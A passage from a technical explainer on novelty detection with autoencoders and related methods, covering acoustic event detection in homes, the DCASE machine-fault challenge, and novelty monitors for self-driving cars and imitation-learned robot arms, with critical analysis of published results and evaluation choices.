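1. Cut the waveform into frames of 30 milliseconds, or 480 samples, starting a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Neighbouring frames therefore share two-thirds of their samples.
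2. Calculate how much energy each frame contains at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy in 26 overlapping bands spaced on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
4. Replace each band's energy M with log(M + 1), because perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of energy.
5. Subtract the band's value in the previous frame to get its change.

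If the energy in a band rises from 3 to 8, for example, its logarithmic value rises from 1.39 to 2.20, a change of 0.81. The 26 band values, their 26 changes, the frame's total energy and the change in that energy make 54 features.

An LSTM denoising autoencoder then reconstructs the 54 features of every frame. Its best version is bidirectional, with three layers of 216 units in each direction. These layers are four times as wide as the input, so they form no bottleneck. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 worked best.

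The error for a frame is the average distance between its 54 standardised features and the network's outputs. The detector compares this error signal with a multiple of its median. Averaging can hide a novelty that occupies a single band. If a whistle raises one band by five standard deviations and the network does not reproduce the rise at all, that band's value adds only 5/54, or about 0.09, to the frame's error.

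### Screams in a living room

The normal data were recordings of a family of two adults and two children talking, eating, playing and watching television in their living room. Marchi and colleagues trained on 100 minutes of these recordings. For testing, they took about 70 more minutes and digitally inserted 267 sounds from a public sound library.

| Inserted sound | Number | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|
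| Alarms | 76 | 435.8 |
| Screams | 111 | 214.6 |
| Falls | 48 | 89.5 |
| Breaking objects | 32 | 70.4 |

They compared the autoencoders with two older models of normal sound. A Gaussian mixture model describes the features as a blend of several Gaussian distributions and ignores the order of the frames. A hidden Markov model adds hidden states that follow one another in time, each with its own distribution of features.

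| Detector | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.894 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.914 |
| LSTM, bottleneck | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.891 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, bottleneck | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.913 |
| LSTM, denoising | 0.942 | 0.906 | 0.924 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, denoising | 0.947 | 0.920 | 0.934 |

Denoising raised the F-measure by 0.033 for the one-way network and 0.021 for the bidirectional one. Without it, even the bidirectional network did no better than the hidden Markov model. However, the best denoising networks were also larger, with several layers of 156 to 256 hidden units, while the bottleneck networks had at most 54. Marchi and colleagues widened the bottleneck to check whether size explained the gain. The F-measure stayed around 0.913, but they didn't test layers wider than the input. Some of the gain may therefore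 come from the larger network that denoising makes usable.

#### What the best result leaves out

The 0.934 is also the best of many results, because Marchi and colleagues evaluated every layout after each of 100 passes through the training data. They published results for the two best layouts of each kind. The six bidirectional denoising results average 0.928, and each was already selected as a best result. They had only 21 settings to choose from for the hidden Markov model. Its deficit of 0.020 was significant at the 1% level, but the significance test does not correct for choosing the winning network on the test data.

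The scoring also gives more weight to long sounds, because it counts time steps instead of events. Alarms make up 28% of the events but 54% of the novel time. With a recall of 0.920, the best detector missed about 65 seconds of novel sound, which is nearly the total length of the 32 sounds of breaking objects. The F-measure alone does not show whether the detector missed short pieces of many sounds or most of one kind of sound.

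Inserting sounds gives exact labels, and nobody has to stage a fall. But the inserted sounds came from other microphones and rooms, with their own echoes and background hiss, so a detector could respond to those differences instead of to the scream. The family also doesn't react to an inserted scream, whereas a real one would probably change what everyone in the room is doing.

The choice of sounds guarantees premise 3, that the detected novelties matter, because every inserted sound warrants an alarm. The test has no separate category of harmless new sounds, such as that of a recently bought blender. The test of premise 1, that error is low on new normal inputs, is also easy, because the training and test backgrounds were randomly chosen sequences from the same home.

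The precision of 0.947 would not hold in an ordinary home. It implies false alarms during about 1.2% of the normal time. At that rate, a detector running all day would raise false alarms for about 18 minutes, and on most days there would be no screams to detect, so every alarm would be false.

### Predicting the next frame

Later in 2015, the group replaced reconstruction with prediction in *Non-linear prediction with LSTM recurrent neural networks for acoustic novelty detection* (Marchi, Vesperini and colleagues, 2015). Their broader comparison, *Deep Recurrent Neural Network-Based Autoencoders for Acoustic Novelty Detection* (2017), gives results for both approaches on the household recordings. In the table, a "plain" network has neither added noise nor a compressed code.

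| Network | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain | 0.891 | 0.921 |
| LSTM, bottleneck | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| LSTM, denoising | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| Bidirectional, plain | 0.894 | 0.941 |
| Bidirectional, bottleneck | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Bidirectional, denoising | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Prediction improved every network and helped the plain ones most. It also reduced the benefit of denoising, probably because both techniques keep the network from copying its input. With one-way LSTMs, denoising beat the bottleneck by 0.033 when reconstructing and by 0.017 when predicting.

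The overlap between frames weakens this protection for short forecasts. A frame that starts 10 milliseconds later shares 20 of its 30 milliseconds with the current one, so the network has already received most of the sound it must forecast. Frames three steps apart don't overlap. The bidirectional denoising network did best at that distance, while the one-way denoising network did best at one step.

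At ten steps, or 100 milliseconds, performance fell as low as 0.862. Marchi and colleagues explain that normal sounds with a fast rhythm became hard to forecast, which caused false alarms. The forecast distance is therefore another compromise between premises 1 and 2. A short forecast keeps the error low on normal sounds but may also keep it low on novel ones.

In a standard bidirectional network, the backward LSTM starts at the end of the recording, so it has already processed the "next" frame by the time the network forecasts it. The network then has to recall a frame from a few steps back rather than predict a new one. The one-way figure of 0.942 is therefore a better measure of forecasting performance than the bidirectional results, and the one-way network can also run on live sound.

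### Other rooms and longer events

The 2017 comparison used the household recordings and two other collections, A3Novelty and PROMETHEUS. For A3Novelty, researchers recorded a university laboratory by day and night while a loudspeaker occasionally played screams, falls, breaking objects and sirens. PROMETHEUS contains four scenes: people using a cash machine, an office corridor, a public area outdoors, and a smart home in which professional actors performed scripts that included falls, pain and panic.

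The table gives F-measures. The first row is the calculated score of a detector that always sounds the alarm, assuming scoring is by duration.

| Detector | A3Novelty | Household | Cash machine | Corridor | Outdoors | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant alarm | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| One-class SVM | 0.918 | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.653 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.502 | 0.494 | 0.564 | 0.591 |
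| Hidden Markov model | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.520 | 0.496 | 0.560 | 0.591 |
| Bidirectional bottleneck | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Bidirectional denoising | 0.984 | 0.934 | 0.787 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Bidirectional denoising, prediction | 0.994 | 0.944 | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.667 | 0.656 |

Marchi and colleagues say the mixture and Markov models perform at chance level on the cash-machine and corridor scenes. That seems right for the corridor, where a constant alarm would do just as well, but it is too harsh for the cash machine, where novel sounds fill only 4% of the recording and a constant alarm would score 0.08.

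In A3Novelty, the screams were played through a loudspeaker in the same room as the background sounds and recorded by the same microphones, and the best detector still scored 0.994. This partly eases the concern about inserted sounds, since a detector evidently doesn't need traces of digital editing to find a scream. The evidence is weak, though, because the test has only 13 events, and the differences between 0.984 and 0.994 mean little.

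Loudness may be another reason A3Novelty is easy. For the household test, Marchi and colleagues scaled the inserted sounds to match the background's volume. They suggest this scaling hurt the one-class SVM, which scored 0.634 on that test and 0.918 on A3Novelty. The autoencoders' scores dropped much less, so they must be using more than volume.

Among bidirectional networks, the benefit of denoising over a bottleneck ranged from −0.003 on A3Novelty to 0.064 outdoors, and was between 0.003 and 0.021 in the other four scenes. Prediction did better than denoising reconstruction in four scenes and worse in the corridor and outdoors.

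#### Angry voices

The best detector's published average is 0.893, but it is weighted mostly toward A3Novelty and the household recordings. The two hardest scenes, at 0.685 and 0.656, contain long stretches of emotional speech. The outdoor scene has six outbursts of anger that last 49 seconds on average, and the smart-home scene has cries of pain averaging 13 seconds and screams averaging 23 seconds.

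Marchi and colleagues argue that an angry voice can resemble the neutral speech in the training data, so the network reconstructs it well. Premise 2 fails in this case. Speech varies so much that a network able to reproduce all normal speech can probably reproduce much shouting too.

The median threshold probably also contributed, because it rises during long novelties. An outburst of 49 seconds fills at least 24 of the 30 seconds in one sequence, so even a network with a good error signal could miss it. The 2017 comparison applied a similar rule to every detector, so it can't separate the two explanations.

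Memory was also less useful for long events. The best result on the cash-machine scene, 0.816, came from a predictor with no memory, though the scene contains only five screams. The group ran 160,153 experiments in all and kept the optimisation procedure of the earlier studies. Small differences between the best-scoring networks are therefore weak evidence for any particular one.

### A threshold without the test labels

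Nguyen and colleagues tested a different recurrent network on the household recordings in 2019. It processes the waveform directly in blocks of 160 samples, without mel bands. Its internal state includes random variables, and it outputs a probability distribution for the next block. The novelty score is the negative log-probability of each block.

Nguyen and colleagues object that Marchi's detector is not fully unsupervised, because its threshold needs some information about the share of abnormal sound. They set their own threshold from a separate validation set, at three standard deviations below the average log-probability, and got an F-measure of 0.936. When they chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, as Marchi's group had done, they got 0.941.

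The difference of only 0.005 is some of the best support for premise 4 among these experiments, because it means the threshold set from normal data was close to the best possible one on this test. Nguyen and colleagues also allow a few abnormal sounds in the validation set, arguing that a probabilistic model will largely ignore them.

It is less clear whether the random state helps. Nguyen and colleagues' network beat the 2015 reconstruction networks, but the one-way predictor had already reached 0.942 in the 2017 comparison. They also report only their best layout, though they say the others gave similar results.

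By 2019 the household test was nearly solved. Nguyen and colleagues call it "quite simple" and found that their network detected every inserted event. The remaining errors were in timing and would not matter to someone who only needs to know that an event occurred. For example, the network merged three beeps of an alarm into one event, while the labels treat the gaps between the beeps as normal. It also missed the end of the sound of a breaking dish as it faded into the background.

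They also added random noise to the test recordings, and the F-measure stayed between 0.936 and 0.940. But they used the best threshold in this test, not the automatic one, so the stable score may not show resistance to domain shift. Noise could have lowered the probability of every sound, normal and novel, and the best threshold would have moved with it. A detector with a threshold fixed in advance might have raised constant false alarms.

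### Machine sounds in the DCASE challenge

In Task 2 of the DCASE challenge, entrants train a detector on the sounds of healthy machines so that it can recognise faulty ones. Nishida and colleagues describe how the organisers have made the task harder in stages. The 2020 edition introduced the basic one-class task, and the next two editions added domain shift, which can come from changes in speed, load, temperature, microphone position or background noise.

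Since 2023, the organisers have used different types of machine for development and evaluation, to reflect the situation of a customer with a single new machine. They call this the first-shot problem.

The 2026 edition adds a second microphone farther from the machine. Suppose that, in one frequency band, the near microphone picks up 4 units of energy from the machine and 3 from the factory, and the far one picks up 1 and 3. Subtracting the far total from the near one gives 7 − 4 = 3, and if the factory noise doubles, the result is still 10 − 7 = 3. Real noise does not reach both microphones equally, so entrants need a more elaborate method than subtraction. In 2025, the organisers instead supplied recordings of the machine alone or the noise alone, which can be made only if someone can stop the other source.

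For each machine type, entrants get 990 healthy clips from an original condition and 10 from a new one. The test has 100 healthy and 100 faulty clips, drawn from both conditions. The detector is not given each clip's condition and must use one threshold for both.

#### The organisers' autoencoder

The organisers provide an autoencoder as a baseline. It divides the sound into 128 mel bands and joins five consecutive frames into one input of 5 × 128 = 640 numbers. This gives the network some short-term context without a recurrent state. The baseline uses only the first of the two microphone channels.

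The simpler of its two scores is the mean squared error, averaged over the five-frame windows in a clip. The other, selective Mahalanobis, estimates separate covariance matrices for errors in the original and new conditions. For each window, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance with both matrices and keeps the smaller distance.

Suppose an error normally has a variance of 1 in the original condition and 9 in the new one. An error of 3 then has squared distances of 9 and 1, and the detector uses the smaller value, 1. This is right for a healthy clip from the new condition. But a faulty clip from the original condition with the same error also scores 1 instead of 9, so the protection against false alarms lowers recall somewhat. The second matrix is also hard to estimate because it has 205,120 distinct entries and only ten clips are available to estimate them.

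### A healthy machine that sounds faulty

Entrants have the test labels for the 2026 development data, so they can test premise 1 directly. The table gives the AUROC of both baseline scores, averaged over five training runs. "Simulated" recordings combine earlier machine sounds and noise with measured echoes of the laboratory.

| Machine | Squared error, original condition | Squared error, new condition | Mahalanobis, original condition | Mahalanobis, new condition |
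|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.756 | 0.379 | 0.773 | 0.532 |
| Toy car, simulated | 0.696 | 0.612 | 0.695 | 0.666 |
| Fan | 0.615 | 0.469 | 0.600 | 0.451 |
| Gearbox, simulated | 0.682 | 0.498 | 0.745 | 0.527 |
| Slide rail, simulated | 0.673 | 0.451 | 0.664 | 0.492 |
| Bearing, simulated | 0.623 | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.623 |
| Valve, simulated | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.566 | 0.565 |

With squared error, four of the seven machines have an AUC below 0.5 in the new condition. The toy car that the organisers recorded directly has the lowest, 0.379, which means that the healthy car in the new condition looks more novel than the faulty one in 62.1% of pairs. Premise 1 fails here because normal inputs from the new condition have high errors.

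Reversing the score would raise 0.379 to 0.621, but it would also lower 0.756 to 0.244 in the original condition. The detector has no information about the condition, so it could not reverse the score only where that helps.

These figures are easy to misread because DCASE compares each condition's healthy clips with the faulty clips from both conditions. If the new condition raises every score, its healthy clips score higher than many faulty clips from the original condition, which lowers the new condition's figure. Its faulty clips also score higher than the original condition's healthy clips, which raises the original condition's figure. The domain shift may therefore contribute as much to the 0.756 as to the 0.379.

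A simple model shows how much. Suppose that the scores in each group are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, that half of the faulty clips come from each condition, that a fault adds 0.32 to the score and that the new condition adds 1.68. This reproduces both of the toy car's figures, yet within either condition the AUROC is only 0.59. An engineer who set the threshold for 5% false alarms in the original condition would get these results:

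| Toy car in the model | Clips that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Healthy, original condition | 5% |
| Faulty, original condition | 9% |
| Healthy, new condition | 51% |
| Faulty, new condition | 64% |

The alarm responds mostly to the change of condition. Other combinations of scores could produce the same two AUROCs, so the percentages are only an illustration. But in any such combination, many healthy clips from the new condition must score higher than faulty ones.

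The ten extra clips do little to prevent this, because training minimises the average error over all 1,000. Suppose the error is 1 on each original clip and 2 on each new one. Halving the error on the ten new clips lowers the average by 0.01. Reducing the error on the other 990 by just 1% has almost the same effect, so training only weakly favours learning the new condition.

The Mahalanobis score raised the toy car's AUROC in the new condition to 0.532 but lowered the valve's in both conditions. Over the seven machines, it raised the average for the new condition from 0.527 to 0.551 and left the average for the original condition almost unchanged. The simulated toy car's AUROC of 0.696 has a standard deviation of 0.10 over the five runs, so a single training run could easily have given 0.6 or 0.8.

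### Pretrained features and stored clips

An autoencoder that starts from random weights has to use 1,000 clips of one machine to learn which features of a sound matter. A pretrained audio network has already learned from a large and varied collection of recordings. It turns each clip into an embedding, much as a language model does for a text, so the detector does not need a decoder.

1. Pass every healthy training clip through the pretrained network.
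2. Store the resulting embeddings in a list, called a memory bank.
3. Convert a new clip in the same way, and use its distance to the nearest stored embedding as the novelty score.

A memory bank handles rare conditions better than a model trained to minimize average error. A healthy clip from the new condition scores as normal if it is close to just one of the ten stored clips from that condition, however far it is from the other 990.

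The two conditions still differ in density. Suppose each embedding is a single number. The 990 original clips lie between 0 and 1, about 0.001 apart, and the ten new ones lie between 5 and 6, about 0.1 apart. A faulty clip at 1.03 is 0.03 from its nearest neighbour, but a healthy clip from the new condition could be just as far from its own, so the detector cannot distinguish them.

Dividing each distance by the usual spacing around the matched clip corrects this. The healthy clip's score becomes 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, and the faulty clip's becomes 0.03/0.001 = 30. The difference in spacing is much smaller in embeddings with many dimensions. If the clips vary in ten independent directions, having 99 times as many clips reduces the typical distance by a factor of only about 1.6. That difference can still matter when a fault changes the sound only slightly.

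As with text, the result also depends on what the embedding preserves. A network trained to distinguish a dog from a drill may give a healthy drill and a worn one nearly the same embedding. One remedy is to train the network further on a task that depends on small differences, such as recognising a machine's speed or load from its sound. For the 2026 data, the organisers disclosed such details for only three of the seven development machines and three of the five others.

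A memory bank can also compare the detector's own features with those of known clips, so it does not require pretraining. Pretrained features provide information that the healthy clips lack, whereas the memory bank keeps a small group of normal examples from being lost in an average.

### The 2026 ranking

The final evaluation used five other machines: a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower with a dust collector. The official score is the harmonic mean of all the AUROCs and partial AUROCs. Low values lower a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, so a detector with 0.8 in one condition and 0.4 in the other gets 0.53 instead of 0.6. The table gives official scores from DCASE and the AUROC for each machine, which combines both conditions.

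| System | Rank | Official score | Drone | Toothbrush | Sewing machine | Sander | Blower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL, best entry | 1 | 0.702 | 0.718 | 0.684 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.886 |
| Baseline, squared error | 68 | 0.598 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.631 | 0.532 | 0.778 |
| Baseline, Mahalanobis | 137 | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.416 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.762 |

MERL (Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories) won by a wide margin, with the best entry from any other team scoring 0.655. Only 28 of the 52 teams submitted an entry that beat the plain autoencoder. Chance is about 0.5, so even the winning score reflects a large overlap between healthy and faulty machines.

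Resistance to domain shift explains much of the ranking. MERL's best entry averaged 0.738 in one recording condition and 0.728 in the other. An entry from the team listed as XJU, which came 105th, averaged 0.736 and 0.482 in the same two conditions. The 0.482 score presumably belongs to the condition with only ten training clips.

Entrants could change the features, the training, the score and the use of the second microphone all at once, so their ranking does not show how much any one change, such as using pretrained features or a memory bank, helped.

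#### Development scores are a poor guide

Average AUROC on the development machines was a poor basis for choosing between the two baselines. The Mahalanobis score was slightly ahead on those machines, at 0.611 against 0.601, but did clearly worse on the evaluation machines, largely because its AUROC for the toothbrush clips was below chance.

The same thing happened to some entrants on a larger scale. One system reached an AUROC of 0.920 on the development fan, far above MERL's 0.576, but finished 140th in the evaluation. Another reached 0.902 on the development valve and finished 127th. These systems may have suited those machines, or their designers may have tuned them too closely to the labelled test clips. Either way, a high score on one machine is weak evidence of how well a system will work on a customer's new machine.

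#### Thresholds on the evaluation machines

The official score needs no threshold, but DCASE also publishes the precision, recall and F-measure that each system achieved with its own threshold. Half of the test clips are faulty, so a system that raises an alarm for every clip has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F-measure of 0.667. Several systems, including those ranked 29th and 32nd, did this on all five machines.

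On four of the five machines, MERL's winning entry had an F-measure between 0.563 and 0.650, lower than that of a constant alarm. On the fifth, the blower, it scored 0.755 and caught every fault, but it also raised an alarm for about 65% of the healthy clips, for a precision of 0.606. Other systems raised too few alarms. The one ranked 20th caught only about 10 to 17% of the faults on each machine, mostly with high precision.

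These results are much worse for premise 4 than those of the household test. Nguyen and colleagues lost almost no performance by setting a threshold in advance when they were detecting loud events against a familiar background. When the faults were faint, conditions changed and nobody had tuned the system for the machine, even the detector that ranked clips best had no threshold an operator could use.

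## Unfamiliar observations and the agents that act on them

Detectors for documents and machine sounds leave a person to decide how to respond. When software uses the input to steer a car or move a robot arm, there may be no time for that, and an unfamiliar input matters only if it leads to a bad action. Driving and robotics are therefore a good test of premise 3, that the inputs a model flags as novel are the ones that matter. The digit and household tests made this premise true by construction, but a driving test can check it against whether the car stays on the road.

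A control agent repeatedly chooses actions to carry out a task. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses the next action using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. A neural network policy for driving outputs a steering angle for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. A novelty detector can run alongside the policy.

1. Save the observations on which the policy was trained.
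2. Train an autoencoder on them.
3. Give each new observation to both the policy and the autoencoder.
4. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, slow down, switch to a safer controller or ask a person to take over.

The detector and the driving network have only their training data in common. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives this as the main criticism of one such detector, because the reconstruction error contains no information about how the driving network works.

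### Reconstruction error and steering error

An early detector was more closely connected to the policy. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, written by Pomerleau in the early 1990s, describes a network that steered a test vehicle, the Navlab, from images of 30 × 32 pixels. The network learned to steer from several hundred images recorded while a person drove for about three minutes. Pomerleau added 960 outputs that reconstructed the image from the same few hidden units that produced the steering direction, so the policy and the autoencoder shared one code.

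His score was 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the image I and its reconstruction R:

ρ = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here I × R is the pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's pixel values. If three pixels are (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and the output is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the squared error is 0.14 but the correlation is 1, so the score is zero. A change in overall brightness or contrast therefore does not trigger an alarm by itself.

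Pomerleau compared this score with the difference between the network's steering and a person's over a quarter of a mile. The road began as a single lane, like the training road, and became a two-lane street. The score and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92, which is direct evidence for premise 3, but it comes from one drive with one large change. If both had jumped by seven standard deviations halfway along, their correlation would have been about the same even if they were unrelated on each type of road.

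The Navlab drove faster when the reconstruction was more accurate. Pomerleau also ran networks trained on different roads in parallel and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. With this arrangement, the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. A high error from every network would indicate that none suited the road.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that navigated from camera images with the help of a deep network. The robot reverted to a safe, slower behaviour when the error of a separate autoencoder showed that an image was novel. In familiar types of environment, it travelled 50% faster than a robot that always used the safe behaviour.

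They argue that such a robot can work in any environment without concern for whether its training was appropriate. This claim is too strong, because it requires premise 2 to hold wherever the navigation network fails. For example, a blank wall close to the camera fills the image with nearly uniform colour, and autoencoders often reproduce simple images well, even unfamiliar ones.

### Three meanings of an alarm

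An alarm from an observation monitor could mean that the observation is unfamiliar, that the policy cannot handle the situation, or that a failure is imminent. Reconstruction error measures only unfamiliarity. Three hypothetical cases on a road from the training data show that these conditions do not always occur together.

| Case | Unfamiliar observation? | Beyond the policy? | Failure imminent? |
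|---|---|---|---|
| New billboard beside the road | Yes | No | No |
| Small obstacle in the lane | Slightly | Yes, if training had no obstacles | Yes |
| Normal view, failed brakes | No | Yes | When the car next has to stop |

A novelty detector may raise a false alarm at the billboard and may miss the obstacle. The failed brakes do not affect the images until the car fails to slow down, and even then each image may look normal on its own. Detecting the failure requires comparing the car's actions with its motion, which is what detectors for changed dynamics do.

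#### Why the background dominates

Squared pixel error gives every pixel the same weight, so a large patch of scenery can outweigh a small hazard. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and normal images have an average squared error of 0.010 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, at 0.016.

The billboard covers 1,000 pixels and adds 0.09 to the squared error of each. This raises the average squared error to 0.019 and triggers an alarm. An obstacle 40 metres ahead covers only 20 pixels. Even if it adds the maximum error of 1 to each, the average rises only to 0.012.

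The obstacle covers more pixels as the car approaches, reaching the 60 needed for an alarm at 23 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 29 metres to stop, so the detector finds the obstacle too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) makes the same objection to autoencoders trained on raw images. The shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign should not affect steering, but both affect the reconstruction error. The paper proposes using the features that are salient to the trained driving model instead.

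Suppose a lane-keeping policy computes only the positions of the two road edges. The billboard does not change these positions, so a score based on them would correctly stay low. But the score would also stay low for the obstacle, which does not change them either. Training on empty roads would not lead the policy to compute a feature for the obstacle. Scoring the policy's features reduces false alarms from scenery, but it can also make the detector miss hazards that the policy does not detect.

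A compromise is to make the policy's code retain more information than steering requires. Pomerleau's network did this because its hidden units also had to reconstruct the image. He worried that encoding irrelevant features might make the steering worse, though he had not observed this. Separate hidden units would remove the risk, but he did not know whether the reconstruction error would then still predict steering error. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, also built detection into the driving network, using its learned code to find situations it had not been sufficiently trained on.

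### Simulated cars in bad weather

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested whether reconstruction error gives warning of a crash. They trained three driving networks on three simulated tracks in good conditions, then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, covering eight sets of conditions, including the normal one.

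Their detector, SelfOracle, averages the pixel error over several recent frames. It fits a gamma distribution, which suits positive, skewed values, to the errors from normal driving and sets the threshold at its 95th or 99th percentile. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

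The table gives totals for the three driving networks at the 95th percentile. The false-alarm columns show the share of safe windows with an alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
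| Autoencoder, five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM predictor | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The LSTM ranks the windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder but predicts only a tenth of the crashes, because its threshold is much too high. The threshold was meant to allow about 5% false alarms in normal driving but produced none, which was a sign of the problem.

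DeepRoad compares features from a pretrained image classifier with those of stored training images instead of reconstructing the input. This approach worked well for text. DeepRoad's poor result here is only weak evidence against it, because the features were compressed to three numbers per image and Stocco and Calzana had to write their own version of the program.

In the paper's results, the threshold that predicts 77% of crashes has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% in normal conditions, not the 1% given in the introduction. The stricter threshold lowers the rate to 0.2% but predicts only 56% of crashes. With one decision every three seconds, a 4.6% rate would mean about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather.

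#### Unfamiliar weather is not always dangerous

In the altered conditions, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, in which an image was unfamiliar enough to trigger an alarm but no crash was about to happen. The false-alarm rate was more than twice as high as in good weather, so the weather itself raised the score.

Even so, an AUROC of 0.924 suggests a strong link between unfamiliarity and crashes. The test conditions made that link easier to find, because heavier rain or fog makes both the image less familiar and the driving harder. The test included no harmless change like the billboard and no small obstacle.

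The reported warning time has the same problem. Stocco and Calzana found that prediction was only slightly worse six seconds before a crash than closer to it. They caution that the tracks may explain this, since the weather changed smoothly over a minute and the images were already unusual long before the crash. The early warnings may therefore reflect bad weather without indicating where the car will leave the road.

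Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, chose changes known to cause errors. In their first simulated car, a network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake. Rain could make the estimate so wrong that the car hit the obstacle. A second car steered directly from images, and an attacker painted lines on the road to lead it along a different path.

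They scored each image with a variational autoencoder or with Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a centre in a learned code, and converted the scores to conformal p-values. They then combined several p-values into a quantity that grows when many of them are small:

M = Π ε p_i^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves M unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by 125. The full method averages M over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose one.

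In the braking test, the detector had a delay of less than a second and raised very few false alarms. Its computing time was similar to that of the networks it monitored, so it could run in real time. The painted lines are a useful test because, unlike rain, they change only part of the image.

M would rarely become large for ordinary independent p-values. But the autoencoder version computes several p-values from random reconstructions of the same image, and these are not independent. If one rare but normal image gives ten p-values of 0.01, M rises by a factor of almost ten million. Repeating the reconstruction reduces random variation in the score but does not provide ten separate observations.

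### Robot arms that learn from successful runs

Many robot arms now learn by imitation, from recordings of people controlling the arm to complete a task. These recordings contain few or no failures, which suits a one-class detector. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested nine novelty scores on such robots, without using failed runs to train the detectors or set the threshold.

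The simulated tasks were to put a square nut on a peg, move a can between bins, pass a hammer from one arm to another, and assemble a frame. Two real arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The team also changed the conditions, for example by raising the simulated camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. The table gives the policies' success rates on five of the tasks.

| Task | Change | Success, familiar conditions | Success, changed conditions |
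|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | Camera raised | 98% | 84% |
| Pass a hammer | Camera raised | 85% | 63% |
| Assemble a frame | Camera raised | 77% | 53% |
| Fold a towel | Towel crumpled, spatula added | 96% | 58% |
| Clean up a spill | Green towel instead of white or grey | 82% | 52% |

These figures show the difference between unfamiliarity and failure more clearly than the driving tests do. The changes made failure more common, but the policy still succeeded in most runs on every task in the table. A perfect detector of the raised camera would raise an alarm on every run with that change, and 84% of those alarms on the can task would be false. It would also miss the 23% of ordinary frame-assembly runs that failed. A good failure detector therefore has to respond to what happens during the run, not just to the changed conditions.

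#### Which scores worked

Most of the scores use the policy's own image features and the robot's joint positions instead of raw pixels. The table compares four of the nine scores by counting how often each was the best or among the top three on two measures of accuracy. Together, the two measures give 16 comparisons in simulation and 12 on the real arms.

| Score | What it measures | Simulation: top three, best | Real arms: top three, best |
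|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Output of a network that turns observations into noise | 11, 9 or 10 | 9, 7 |
| Random network distillation | Error in imitating a fixed random network | 10, 2 | 8, 0 |
| STAC | Disagreement between successive action plans | 9, 4 | Not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | Distance to the nearest of 64 typical observations | 3, 0 | 7, 1 |

The paper gives both 9 and 10 as the number of simulated comparisons that logpZO won. Random network distillation trains a second network to match the output of a random one on normal data. Their outputs should differ on unfamiliar inputs because the second network was not trained on them.

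Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary autoencoder, but logpZO is closely related to one. Its network f learns to predict the difference between random Gaussian noise Z and an observation O, given a mixture of the two:

f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O

Here s ranges from 0 (pure observation) to 1 (pure noise). The score for a new observation O is ‖O + f(O, 0)‖².

When s is 0, the input contains no information about Z. If the noise is drawn independently and averages zero, the best prediction of Z − O is −O. The network's negated output is then a reconstruction of O, and the score is the squared reconstruction error. Larger values of s add noise to the input during training, as in a denoising autoencoder.

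Xu and colleagues describe the score as a likelihood and expect a familiar observation to produce something like Gaussian noise. By the calculation above, it should produce values close to zero instead. The score can still rank observations correctly, but it has the same main risk as reconstruction error, since a network that learned to output −O for every observation would not detect any unfamiliar observations.

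The success of logpZO suggests that reconstruction is still competitive when applied to the policy's features. However, Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made too little use of the images.

#### Missed failures and false alarms

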